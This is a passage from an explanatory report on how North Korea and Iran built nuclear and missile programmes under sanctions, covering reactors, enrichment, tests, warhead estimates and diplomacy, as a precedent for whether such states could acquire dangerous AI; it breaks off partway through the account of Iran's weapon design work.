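# How North Korea and Iran acquired nuclear and missile technology, and whether similar states could acquire dangerous AI

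## Which two states are these, and what does a nuclear-armed missile require?

North Korea and Iran are two heavily sanctioned states that built nuclear and missile programmes in defiance of the UN Security Council. North Korea, formally the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), carried out its first nuclear test in 2006 and has since acquired nuclear warheads and intercontinental missiles. Iran built a large missile force and enriched uranium to just below the level a bomb needs, but it has no known weapon. Both relied on foreign help, smuggling, theft and decades of steady spending. Their record is the closest precedent for judging whether a similar state could acquire dangerous artificial intelligence (AI).

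### North Korea

One family has ruled North Korea since the state's founding in 1948. Kim Il Sung, who came to power with Soviet backing, governed until his death in 1994. His son Kim Jong Il ruled until 2011, and his grandson Kim Jong Un has ruled since. They have governed through the Workers' Party of Korea, which tolerates no opposition. The state's doctrine, *juche*, is usually translated as self-reliance. It holds that a country should depend on no foreign power for its politics, economy or defence. Kim Il Sung developed the doctrine in the 1950s and 1960s, when he was taking aid from both Moscow and Beijing and wanted neither to control him. From the beginning, self-reliance meant freedom from foreign control more than doing without foreign goods.

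North Korea's parliament amended the constitution in March 2026, and the new text makes the leader central to the state. The preamble, as translated in *Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)* (Pyongyang Examiner, 2026), makes "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" the state's sole guiding principle and commits the country to a "revolutionary line of independence". The chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, commands the nuclear forces and may delegate the authority to use them, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy*.

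It is fair to call this government ideological, but its ideology can change. Reunification with the South was an official goal for some seven decades. In late 2023 Kim declared that the two Koreas were separate and hostile states, and the constitution no longer includes that goal. Edward Howell, an Oxford scholar interviewed in Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), reads the change as confirming that Pyongyang wants nothing to do with Seoul. But Korea JoongAng Daily noted that the new text does not name the South as the principal enemy, so the drafters may have wanted some flexibility. The government has shown no such flexibility on nuclear weapons recently. At a party meeting in June, Kim called for a larger arsenal "with a goal of overtaking the world", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea vows to expand nuclear arsenal at key party meeting* (2026). In October the foreign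 ministry responded to a Western statement on sanctions by insisting that pressure would not affect the country's nuclear status, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

North Korea's government is much less isolated than its ordinary citizens, few of whom can travel or use the internet. China accounts for nearly all of the country's recorded trade. The best recent evidence on its other foreign income comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 governments that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts between 35,600 and 101,280 North Korean workers in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia, and estimates that they earned the state $450 million to $800 million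 in 2025. The state keeps 80 to 90% of their wages. The upper figure for workers is almost three times the lower one, and the estimates come largely from governments that oppose North Korea, so they give only an order of magnitude. Even the low estimates, though, would mean that the government is far from isolated.

Russia, already a customer of North Korea, signed a mutual defence treaty with it in June 2024. The *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) from Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the UN Security Council's work, cites two estimates of what Russia has received. A South Korean state-funded institute estimated that North Korea had sent 21,000 troops to Russia by December 2025. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that North Korea had shipped between eight million and 11 million rounds of ammunition since mid-2023.

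North Korea has also bargained when it saw something to gain. It froze its plutonium production in 1994 in return for fuel oil and a promise of power reactors, and Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump three times in 2018 and 2019.

### Iran

Iran became an Islamic republic after the 1979 revolution overthrew the shah. Its founder, Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, taught that a senior Islamic jurist should govern until the return of the hidden imam whom most Shia Muslims await. Under this doctrine, called "guardianship of the jurist", a cleric known as the Supreme Leader ranks above the elected president and parliament. The Assembly of Experts, a body of clerics, chooses the Supreme Leader, who has authority over the armed forces, the judiciary and state broadcasting. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, runs the missile programme and has great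 influence in politics and business.

It is unclear who actually governs Iran now. American and Israeli strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Supreme Leader since 1989, on 28 February 2026, and the Assembly of Experts chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March (ABP Live, *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*, 2026). Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. Formally, the Leader's authority is unchanged. Written orders still go out in Mojtaba's name, and under Article 176 of the constitution, decisions of the Supreme National Security Council take effect only when the Leader confirms them (Outlook India, *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*).

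In practice, however, six members of that council make the big decisions together, including those on nuclear policy, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. Four are generals or former IRGC commanders, and the two civilians are President Masoud Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi.

Pezeshkian is a source for both versions. He told CBS that a team of six makes decisions by coordination, and on 9 November he said that Mojtaba Khamenei had ordered officials to seek a negotiated end to the standoff with the United States. Both statements could be true. Outsiders cannot reliably tell how much of what appears under the Leader's name comes from him.

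Iran's ideology includes foreign policy aims in a way that North Korea's does not. Hostility to Israel and the United States is close to a founding principle, and Tehran has armed like-minded movements abroad for decades. Iran has still dealt with its enemies when it needed to. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s it secretly bought American anti-tank missiles, some of them through Israel, and in 2015 it accepted limits on its nuclear work in exchange for relief from sanctions. The present leadership is bargaining too, from a weak position. On 9 November Qatari diplomats took a proposal to the White House under which nuclear inspectors could return within two days of American acceptance. Two days later Mohsen Rezaei, the council's secretary, declared that not "a single particle" of enriched material would leave the country. Hindustan Times reports both events. Together they look like ordinary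 haggling in which the uranium is the asset Iran least wants to give up.

Iran is also harder to cut off than North Korea because it has oil. China bought most of its exports before the war. The United States has since blockaded Iran's ports, and exports in September averaged about 260,000 barrels a day, roughly one-sixth of the earlier flow. Iran still sends gas to Turkey, cargo trains run from the Caspian ports to Tehran eight times a day, and hard currency reportedly arrives through informal money traders in the United Arab Emirates. So in late 2026 Iran is under a siege imposed by an enemy navy, rather than isolated by its own doctrine.

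North Korea and Iran have dealt with each other since the 1980s, when Iran bought North Korean ballistic missiles to fire at Iraq. North Korea is ruled by a dynasty with an officially atheist past and Iran is a Shia theocracy, so their beliefs have very little in common. But they shared enemies, and both wanted things they could not buy openly.

### What a nuclear-armed missile needs

To threaten a distant enemy with a nuclear weapon, a state needs fissile material, a working warhead and a vehicle to deliver it. Fissile material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that can sustain a bomb's chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, uses rough thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, above which it cannot rule out that a state could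 make a bomb.

Almost no plutonium exists in nature, so a state has to make it in a reactor. Some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and then decays into plutonium. Workers remove the intensely radioactive spent fuel and chemically separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding, a process called reprocessing. This route needs fairly little uranium, but a working reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect.

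The uranium route to a bomb requires enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and about 90% counts as weapons grade. The two varieties behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers separate them using the tiny difference in their weight. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, the heavier atoms drift towards the wall, and the gas nearer the middle comes out slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that a plant links thousands of them together. The standard measure of enrichment effort is separative work.

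Most of that effort comes early. For example, a hypothetical plant that loses no uranium-235 could start with 1,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains about 7.1 kg of that isotope.

- To reach 3.67%, the ceiling Iran accepted in 2015, the plant must strip out about 806 kg of uranium-238. Some 194 kg of material remains.
- To reach 60%, the level of Iran's most enriched stock, it must strip out another 182 kg or so, which leaves about 12 kg.
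- To reach 90% it has only about 4 kg more to remove.

Real plants lose some uranium-235, and the formula for separative work accounts for more than bulk, but well over nine-tenths of the work of making weapons-grade uranium is still done by the time it reaches 60% enrichment. Analysts therefore watch breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. A stock at 60% shortens that time drastically. Breakout time covers only the material, so a state that has made enough of it does not yet have a weapon.

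The remaining step is weaponisation, which means turning fissile material into a device that explodes and fits on a missile. The general physics has been in the open literature for decades, and American scientists trusted their uranium bomb design enough that the United States used it on Hiroshima without a full test. A missile warhead must also be small and light, survive the shaking of launch, and still work after the heat of re-entry.

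The main delivery vehicle in both countries is the ballistic missile, a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts in an arc to its target. Missiles with a range above 5,500 km are called intercontinental, and their warheads re-enter the atmosphere at around seven kilometres a second. A rocket can't carry a heavy warhead as far as a light one, though a state can compensate for the extra weight with a bigger rocket, up to a point.

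Fissile material is usually the hardest of the three parts to obtain. During the Second World War the United States spent roughly four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money on the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and only a few per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The plants are large and need dual-use goods, such as vacuum pumps and special steel, which have both civilian and weapons uses and which exporting governments try to control. Inspectors can measure what goes in and out of a plant, and an air force can bomb it. A warhead design is easier to hide because it fits in a briefcase. Japan is an exception because it already owns tonnes of separated plutonium from its civil power industry, so whether it builds a bomb is a political choice. But for a poor state starting from nothing, getting the material largely determines how long a bomb takes.

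### The sanctions

The Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the first nuclear test, and tightened them sharply in 2016 and 2017. Rathbone and Jeydel, in *Introductory Note to United Nations Security Council Resolutions 2321, 2371, & 2375*, described the later measures as an attempt to cut the country off from nearly all trade and investment. A panel of experts reported on breaches until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) took over that October. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it has published three reports, on military cooperation with Russia, cyber activity and overseas labour. It has no UN mandate, so some Council members give it less authority than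 the old panel, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, through resolution 1737, and set up the 1737 Committee to oversee them. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, led to their removal on 16 January 2016. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran then began to exceed the deal's limits. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback" clause, which no permanent member could veto, and the UN measures returned on the night of 27 to 28 September. They include an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment and reprocessing, and a ban on activity related to missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, as Nichols (2025) reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed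 on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*.

Russia and China deny that the restored sanctions are lawful. In March 2026 they tried to stop the Council from discussing the 1737 committee but lost the vote 11 to 2, according to Reuters' *US and allies clash Russia and China over Iran nuclear program* (2026). In September the committee still had no chair, as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reported. Both sanctions regimes are therefore in force, but two of the Council's five permanent members are unwilling to help enforce them, which makes banned goods considerably easier to buy.

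### The terms for AI

The AI models discussed here are very long lists of numbers called weights. Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Both training and inference require compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute in one concentrated effort, while the compute needed for inference grows with the number of users or tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Most developers of frontier models keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, but developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Unlike plutonium, weights can be copied, and whoever copies them has the model, though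 they still need chips to run it. A dangerous AI capability is one that gives a state a means of large-scale harm or control it would otherwise lack, such as automated cyberattack, help with weapons, or near-total surveillance of its population.

The question is whether a poor or sanctioned state that acquired the bomb, or came close, could get dangerous AI in similar ways, by stealing a model, copying one, or smuggling in the chips to build and run its own. North Korea has "a few dozen" nuclear warheads, according to an April 2026 estimate by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi, and is building more. Iran is under blockade and has no known bomb, and IAEA inspectors cannot say where its 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium is, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

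## How did North Korea build its bomb?

North Korea made its first bombs from plutonium and later added a much larger supply of enriched uranium. Nearly all the plutonium work took place at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 90 km north of Pyongyang. The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and supplied a small research reactor for the site. North Korea then used designs that Western countries had published to build a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, which produced the plutonium for the bombs.

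### Soviet training and a research reactor

By the end of 1945, Soviet geologists were searching northern Korea for uranium for Stalin's bomb project. They found mostly poor ore, though later surveys found enough for a small programme. The Soviet Union later trained North Korean scientists. In 1956 Moscow founded a joint research institute at Dubna for scientists from the communist countries, and a month later it signed a research agreement with North Korea. In a 1959 treaty it promised technical help with a nuclear research centre. Szalontai and Radchenko (2006), in *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*, traced these steps through Russian and Hungarian archives. They attribute Soviet generosity largely to rivalry with the United States, which was offering South Korea similar help at the same time.

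In 1963 a team of 40 Soviet experts built the research complex with thousands of North Korean labourers and trained local specialists, the team's leader later told The Moscow Times. The reactor, a Soviet model called the IRT-2000, first sustained a chain reaction in 1965 at a power of 2 megawatts. It reached 4 megawatts in 1974 and 8 in 1987, according to Goldman and Adelfang's *Possible Cooperative Projects for Utilization of IRT-2000 Research Reactor*. It could make very little plutonium, but it was valuable for training the people who ran and upgraded it.

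Moscow was already uneasy in 1963, when its ambassador, Vasily Moskovsky, feared that North Korean uranium and know-how would reach China, which had by then fallen out with the Soviet Union. Soviet specialists stayed but had orders to tell their hosts no more than necessary. One specialist warned the North Koreans that their economy could not support a nuclear weapons programme, and they replied that the workers would agree to work unpaid for several years.

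North Korea then spent two decades asking for a nuclear power station like those the Soviet Union was building in Eastern Europe. Moscow refused in the 1960s and 1970s, and again in 1981. Szalontai attributes the refusals mainly to distrust of Kim Il Sung, whom the Soviets could not control, and notes that North Korean negotiators hurt their own case with threats and insults. In 1976 North Korean diplomats even claimed that their country already had nuclear-tipped missiles. Moscow agreed in the mid-1980s, when it wanted better relations with North Korea. It also pressed North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and North Korea joined in December 1985. The power station was still unbuilt when the Soviet Union collapsed.

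### A reactor from published designs

By then North Korea had nearly finished its own reactor, usually called the 5-megawatt reactor after its electrical output. It started up in 1986. It runs on natural uranium and uses graphite to slow the neutrons and carbon dioxide gas to carry off the heat. Natural uranium fuel suited a country that had uranium mines but no means of enrichment, and reactors of this type are also very good at making plutonium.

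Britain built the first reactor of this type at Calder Hall in the 1950s. *North Korea's Choice*, by Hecker, Lee and Braun, notes that the British design was meant from the outset to produce both power and plutonium. It concludes that North Korea reverse-engineered the type from the extensive public data on Calder Hall and its successors in Japan and Italy. The British government never established that this had happened. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that technical information on Calder Hall had been public for more than 25 years (Hansard, 1992). In another answer recorded in Hansard, he said the government did not know whether North Korea had used British plans, and pointed to "generic similarities". The evidence for copying is therefore the close resemblance between the reactors and the public availability of the data. Szalontai mistakenly calls North Korea's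 reactor an RBMK, the Soviet type that exploded at Chernobyl, but an RBMK is cooled by water and North Korea's reactor is cooled by gas.

North Korea built the reactor and made its fuel at home. By the early 1990s it was producing roughly 6 kg of plutonium a year, about enough for one bomb, according to *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises* (Hecker, 2010). It was also building two larger reactors of the same type, rated at 50 and 200 megawatts.

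The reprocessing plant, which North Korea calls the Radiochemical Laboratory, has a similar history. North Korea based it on a plant at Mol in Belgium that twelve Western countries had run jointly. The Mol plant opened in 1966 and could treat 60 tonnes of spent fuel a year. According to Hecker and colleagues, North Korea enlarged the design to 110 tonnes, with room to double it. A plant of that size made sense only with the bigger reactors.

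### The freeze of 1994 and its collapse

North Korea let IAEA inspectors in for the first time in 1992. It declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, as an experiment. The inspectors concluded from their own measurements that it had separated more, but they could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. Outside estimates ran from 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs. According to Hecker, Pyongyang was apparently surprised by how sophisticated the inspectors' methods were, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. It suspended that decision, but in spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor's spent fuel, removing much of the evidence of what had happened earlier. The United States considered bombing Yongbyon. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June and brought back an offer to negotiate.

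The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea shut the 5-megawatt reactor and the reprocessing plant and stopped building the two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, and about 8,000 spent fuel rods stayed in storage under seal. In return the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two light-water reactors of 1,000 megawatts each, with a target date of 2003 for the reactors. Light-water reactors run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import, and the plutonium they produce is much less suitable for bombs.

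The freeze stopped one small reactor and work on two larger ones. If plutonium output had risen in proportion to power, the two unfinished reactors would have made about 300 kg a year, enough for some 50 bombs. They never ran, and *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* reports that a senior official told Hecker during his 2010 visit that they had become "ruined concrete structures and iron scrap".

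Both sides were slow to carry out the rest of the bargain. Congress disliked paying for the fuel oil, which often arrived late, and the consortium building the new reactors did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. Meanwhile North Korea was secretly acquiring centrifuge technology, much of it from the Pakistani network of A. Q. Khan. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted officials in Pyongyang with the evidence. The Americans said the North Koreans admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied making the admission.

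The agreement collapsed within three months. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea disabled the seals and cameras, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), and the inspectors' monitoring ended on the last day of the year. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, this time without suspending the decision. It restarted the reactor and reprocessed the 8,000 stored rods, which gave it enough plutonium for several bombs.

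Six-country talks produced a second, shorter freeze. North Korea shut the reactor again in July 2007, let inspectors return and blew up the cooling tower in June 2008. It expelled the inspectors in April 2009, after a dispute over verification and the UN's condemnation of a North Korean rocket launch, and they have not returned.

### What Siegfried Hecker saw

Siegfried Hecker, an American metallurgist who ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, is the best outside witness of these years. He visited North Korea seven times between January 2004 and November 2010 and saw the Yongbyon complex on four of those trips. On the first, his hosts showed him a sample of plutonium metal and said it came from the stored rods, because they wanted Washington to know that they had reprocessed them. Hecker noted in the slides for *Return trip to North Korea* (2010) that his hosts had "a specific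 message for each visit". His reports are careful, but they describe what North Korea chose to show him.

On 12 November 2010 his hosts took him and two Stanford colleagues, John Lewis and Robert Carlin, to the fuel fabrication plant. He had last seen the building in February 2008, when he was checking that North Korea had disabled the equipment there for making reactor fuel. Now he looked down from an observation deck on more than a thousand centrifuges in neat rows, where he had expected a few small test groups.

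The chief engineer said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, the linked groups through which the gas passes, with a capacity of 8,000 kg of separative work a year. Construction had begun in April 2009, the month the inspectors left, and had finished a few days before the visit. The control room had flat-screen monitors and would have fitted into a modern American plant, while the reprocessing plant's instruments looked as if they dated from the 1950s. The engineer said that the plant made fuel for a small light-water reactor being built at the site, and that every component was made in North Korea. Hecker got no real answer when he asked how the North Koreans had produced the difficult parts.

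He could not confirm that the machines were running, but judged that they either were or soon would be. He also judged that the hall could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year if North Korea rearranged the cascades. Albright and Brannan (2011), in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, concluded that North Korea had apparently reproduced a more advanced centrifuge than the one Iran had installed in large numbers, and in less time.

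Hecker worried most that nobody had noticed the plant. North Korea had built it inside an existing building at Yongbyon, a site American satellites photographed constantly. He reasoned that an equal or larger plant making bomb material could exist elsewhere. The speed of construction also suggests another site, since it is hard to explain how North Korea installed 2,000 centrifuges in about 19 months without years of earlier work somewhere else. On each of Hecker's six earlier trips, officials had denied having any enrichment programme.

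### Did diplomacy miss its chances?

Hecker's book *Hinge Points* (2023), written with Elliot Serbin, argues that Pyongyang pursued diplomacy and the bomb at the same time, shifting its emphasis as circumstances changed. It says Washington had several chances to strengthen the diplomatic track but walked away, usually without considering what North Korea would then be free to build.

His main example is 2002. The plutonium programme was frozen and under inspection, while the enrichment programme was probably years from producing a bomb. By letting the agreement collapse over enrichment, the Bush administration let North Korea use the frozen plutonium in its first test. He makes similar points about 2005, when American financial measures against a Macau bank holding North Korean money undermined a new joint statement, and about 2012, when Washington dropped a moratorium deal after a satellite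 launch. In Hanoi in 2019, Donald Trump turned down Kim Jong Un's offer to close Yongbyon in return for relief from the main sanctions.

Critics reply that North Korea was cheating throughout. It bought centrifuge technology while receiving American fuel oil, and denied doing so for years afterwards. It also helped Syria build a plutonium reactor during the six-country talks. On this view, the freezes were pauses that North Korea traded for aid, and no offer would have persuaded it to give up the programme.

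The critics are right that North Korea cheated, but the cheating does not justify the 2002 decision. The United States had good reason to confront North Korea over enrichment, and it could have done so without giving up the freeze on plutonium. Some officials wanted to end the agreement anyway. John Bolton, then an under-secretary of state, later described the enrichment intelligence as the hammer he had been looking for to shatter it. North Korea carried out its first nuclear test less than four years after the inspectors left.

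The critics' reply is stronger against the larger hope that a deal would have ended the programme. The centrifuge hall shows that North Korea had kept a second route to the bomb open all along. A longer freeze on plutonium would probably have left it with a uranium bomb some years later, though it would still have had fewer bombs. Hecker concluded in 2010 that waiting, bombing and tighter sanctions would all fail, and the arsenal has grown a great deal since.

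### The six tests

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, all in tunnels under a mountain at Punggye-ri in the north-east. Seismologists estimate the yield, the energy of the explosion, from the size of the tremor and express it in kilotons, or thousands of tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The estimates for North Korea's tests vary because the tremor also depends on the rock and the depth of the device, which North Korea does not disclose.

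| Date | Estimated yield | What the test showed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 kiloton | A plutonium device worked, but poorly. Pyongyang had told Beijing to expect about 4 kilotons. |
| 25 May 2009 | 2 to 5 kilotons | A more successful explosion, which settled most doubts that North Korea could build a bomb. |
| 12 February 2013 | 6 to 16 kilotons | A yield close to Hiroshima's. North Korea claimed a smaller, lighter device. Outsiders could not tell whether it used plutonium or uranium. |
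| 6 January 2016 | 7 to 10 kilotons | North Korea claimed a hydrogen bomb. The yield was far too low for a successful one. |
| 9 September 2016 | 10 to 25 kilotons | North Korea claimed a standard warhead for its missiles. The tremor confirmed only the yield. |
| 3 September 2017 | About 100 to 250 kilotons | An explosion many times larger than any before it, and consistent with the claim of a hydrogen bomb. |

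The tests show that North Korea can build nuclear devices that explode, and the last one was powerful enough to destroy the centre of a large city. They are much weaker evidence of how small and light its warheads are. Nobody outside North Korea has measured one, and the photographs of Kim Jong Un beside supposed warheads, which state media have published since 2016, could show models. But most analysts accept that after six nuclear tests, the last in 2017, North Korea can make a warhead small enough for at least some of its missiles.

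### The enrichment build-up

Plutonium now accounts for a small part of North Korea's bomb material. The 5-megawatt reactor still runs, and the plutonium separated from its fuel in 2025 probably came to between 4 and 6 kg, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025). The growth is in enrichment, where the IAEA has described one expansion after another:

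- **Yongbyon, original plant.** This is the hall that Hecker saw, which North Korea has since enlarged. Grossi told the IAEA's board on 18 November 2026 that builders had started a further extension in mid-September and finished its exterior by late October, as The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reported.
- **Yongbyon, second plant.** Construction began in December 2024. The building has two floors of centrifuges and room for up to 28 cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026). The 2010 hall had six.
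- **Kangson, near Pyongyang.** There are signs that an annex built in 2024 began operating in January 2026.
- **Other sites.** Some reports add a plant at Kusong, in the north-west, which The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) includes in its list. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that four plants were running every day. The IAEA's recent statements describe only Yongbyon and Kangson.

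No inspector has been inside any of these buildings since 2009, and none has ever been inside Kangson, so the IAEA works from satellite images and published photographs. Analysts watched the second Yongbyon plant go up, and by June 2025 Grossi was saying that it resembled Kangson (UN News, 2025). The IAEA firmly identified it as an enrichment plant only after Kim Jong Un toured it in June 2026 and state media published pictures of the centrifuges, which the agency compared with satellite images taken during construction. Satellite images can show a new building with a large power supply and cooling equipment, but not how many centrifuges are inside or how enriched the uranium is, and they did not reveal the 2010 hall at all.

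VERTIC, a British non-profit that studies treaty verification, estimates that North Korea can do 90,900 kg of separative work a year, enough to make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). By the IAEA's threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235, that would be enough for about 13 bombs a year. The estimated capacity is more than 11 times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. The estimate is an upper limit, because the plants would reach it only if they all ran well and made nothing but bomb material.

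Russia may have helped North Korea with some of its more recent nuclear work. 38 North's *Tracing Russian Linkages in North Korea's Expanding Nuclear Complex* (2026) discusses the possibility that Russia has supplied reactors or reactor parts for a nuclear-powered submarine. Nobody has confirmed this, and Grossi said in April that the IAEA had seen nothing in particular to indicate Russian help, according to Dawn's *North Korea boosting ability to make nuclear arms*.

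### How many warheads?

Other current estimates are more precise than Grossi's "few dozen." The Federation of American Scientists put the figure at about 60 in March 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated in its 2025 yearbook that North Korea had assembled around 50 warheads and had enough fissile material for up to 40 more. Some South Korean analysts estimate well over 100.

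These numbers partly count different things. SIPRI counts the warheads North Korea has probably assembled separately from the additional ones it could assemble with the material it has. A headline figure of 90 adds the two together. The higher South Korean figures are mostly calculations of how many bombs the material could make.

The size of North Korea's stock of bomb material is uncertain. Analysts know the amount of plutonium fairly well, because they can tell when the reactor is running and its size limits how much it can make. In 2010 Hecker put the plutonium stock at between 24 and 42 kg, enough for four to eight simple bombs. Uranium is much harder to estimate. The amount depends on how many plants there are, when each one started and how reliably the centrifuges run, all of which are hard to determine from satellite images. An undiscovered plant that had been running for ten years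 could have made enough uranium for dozens more bombs.

Analysts must then assume how much material goes into each warhead. A design that needed half as much uranium would double the count, and a hydrogen bomb may need more material than a simple one. Nobody outside North Korea knows the mix of designs. Around 50 or 60 assembled warheads is a reasonable working estimate, but the true number could be much higher or lower. The rate of production is probably a better guide to the next few years than the present total, and IAEA reports since 2024 suggest that production is rising.

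## How did Iran come close to a bomb?

Iran came close to a bomb by enriching uranium. Its nuclear programme began under the shah with Western reactors. After the revolution, it got centrifuge designs from a Pakistani smuggling network and materials from China. It also ran a project to design a weapon, which it stopped in 2003, but it kept building centrifuges. By June 2025 its stock of 60% enriched uranium was enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further.

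### From the shah's reactors to Natanz

The United States helped Iran start its nuclear programme. It signed a cooperation agreement with Iran in 1957 and supplied a 5-megawatt research reactor in Tehran that started up in 1967. Iran joined the NPT in 1970. In 1974 the shah founded the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran and announced plans for 23,000 megawatts of nuclear power. Kraftwerk Union, a West German company, began building two large reactors at Bushehr on the Gulf coast in 1975. American intelligence analysts had predicted in 1974 that Iran would build nuclear weapons if the shah was still alive in the mid-1980s, Iran had the necessary plants and other countries were building bombs.

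Khomeini's government had little interest in the reactors and let the work stop after 1979. Iraq repeatedly bombed the unfinished buildings at Bushehr in the war of the 1980s. It also used chemical weapons on Iranian troops, and other governments did little about it. This was probably the main reason Iran's leaders changed their minds about nuclear technology. Iran began centrifuge research in 1985, and in 1987 A. Q. Khan's network offered it designs and parts.

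China was the most useful government supplier in these years. It helped equip a nuclear research centre at Isfahan, which still has three Chinese research reactors, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In 1991 it sold Iran about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds, more than half of it uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. Iran did not report the purchase to the IAEA until 2003. By then it had used some of the gas to test centrifuges in secret at a company workshop in Tehran. China also agreed to build a plant at Isfahan to convert mined uranium into uranium hexafluoride. It dropped the project in 1997 under American pressure, but Iran kept the design and built the plant itself.

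Russia took over Bushehr in a 1995 contract worth about $800 million. The two governments also discussed a centrifuge plant, but Boris Yeltsin dropped the idea that May after Bill Clinton objected. Russian engineers had to fit their reactor into a building meant for a German one, and the reactor did not start until 2011. Russia supplies the fuel and takes it back after use, so Iran has had no chance to extract plutonium from it. Iranian engineers gained training at Bushehr, and the plant gave Tehran a civilian reason for wanting fuel, but it contributed no bomb material.

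On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington about two secret sites. One was a plant at Arak for making heavy water, which is used in a type of reactor that is good at making plutonium, and the other was an enrichment plant at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went to Natanz in February 2003 and found more than 100 centrifuges in a pilot plant and an underground hall beside it that Iran planned to fill with over 50,000 centrifuges.

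Iran breached its agreement with the IAEA by hiding the Chinese uranium and the centrifuge tests. Digging the hall in secret was not in itself a breach, because the older safeguards rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) explains in a footnote. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003. It resumed in 2006, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

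### The Amad Plan

While the civilian agency built Natanz, people linked to Iran's defence ministry were working on a warhead. The fullest public account is the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), which draws on intelligence from member states, its own inspections and Iran's answers to its questions. Work began in the late 1980s at a body called the Physics Research Centre. In the early 2000s Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist, led the Amad Plan, a set of projects that included work on detonators, tests with conventional explosives, computer models of a nuclear device and a study of how to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile.

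Foreign knowledge also helped Iran. A specialist who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme worked in Iran from 1996 to 2001. Iran confirmed that he was there but said he was making nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds formed in explosions. The Khan network may also have supplied information on weapon design in the early 1990s, although the IAEA could not trace any Iranian work directly to that information.

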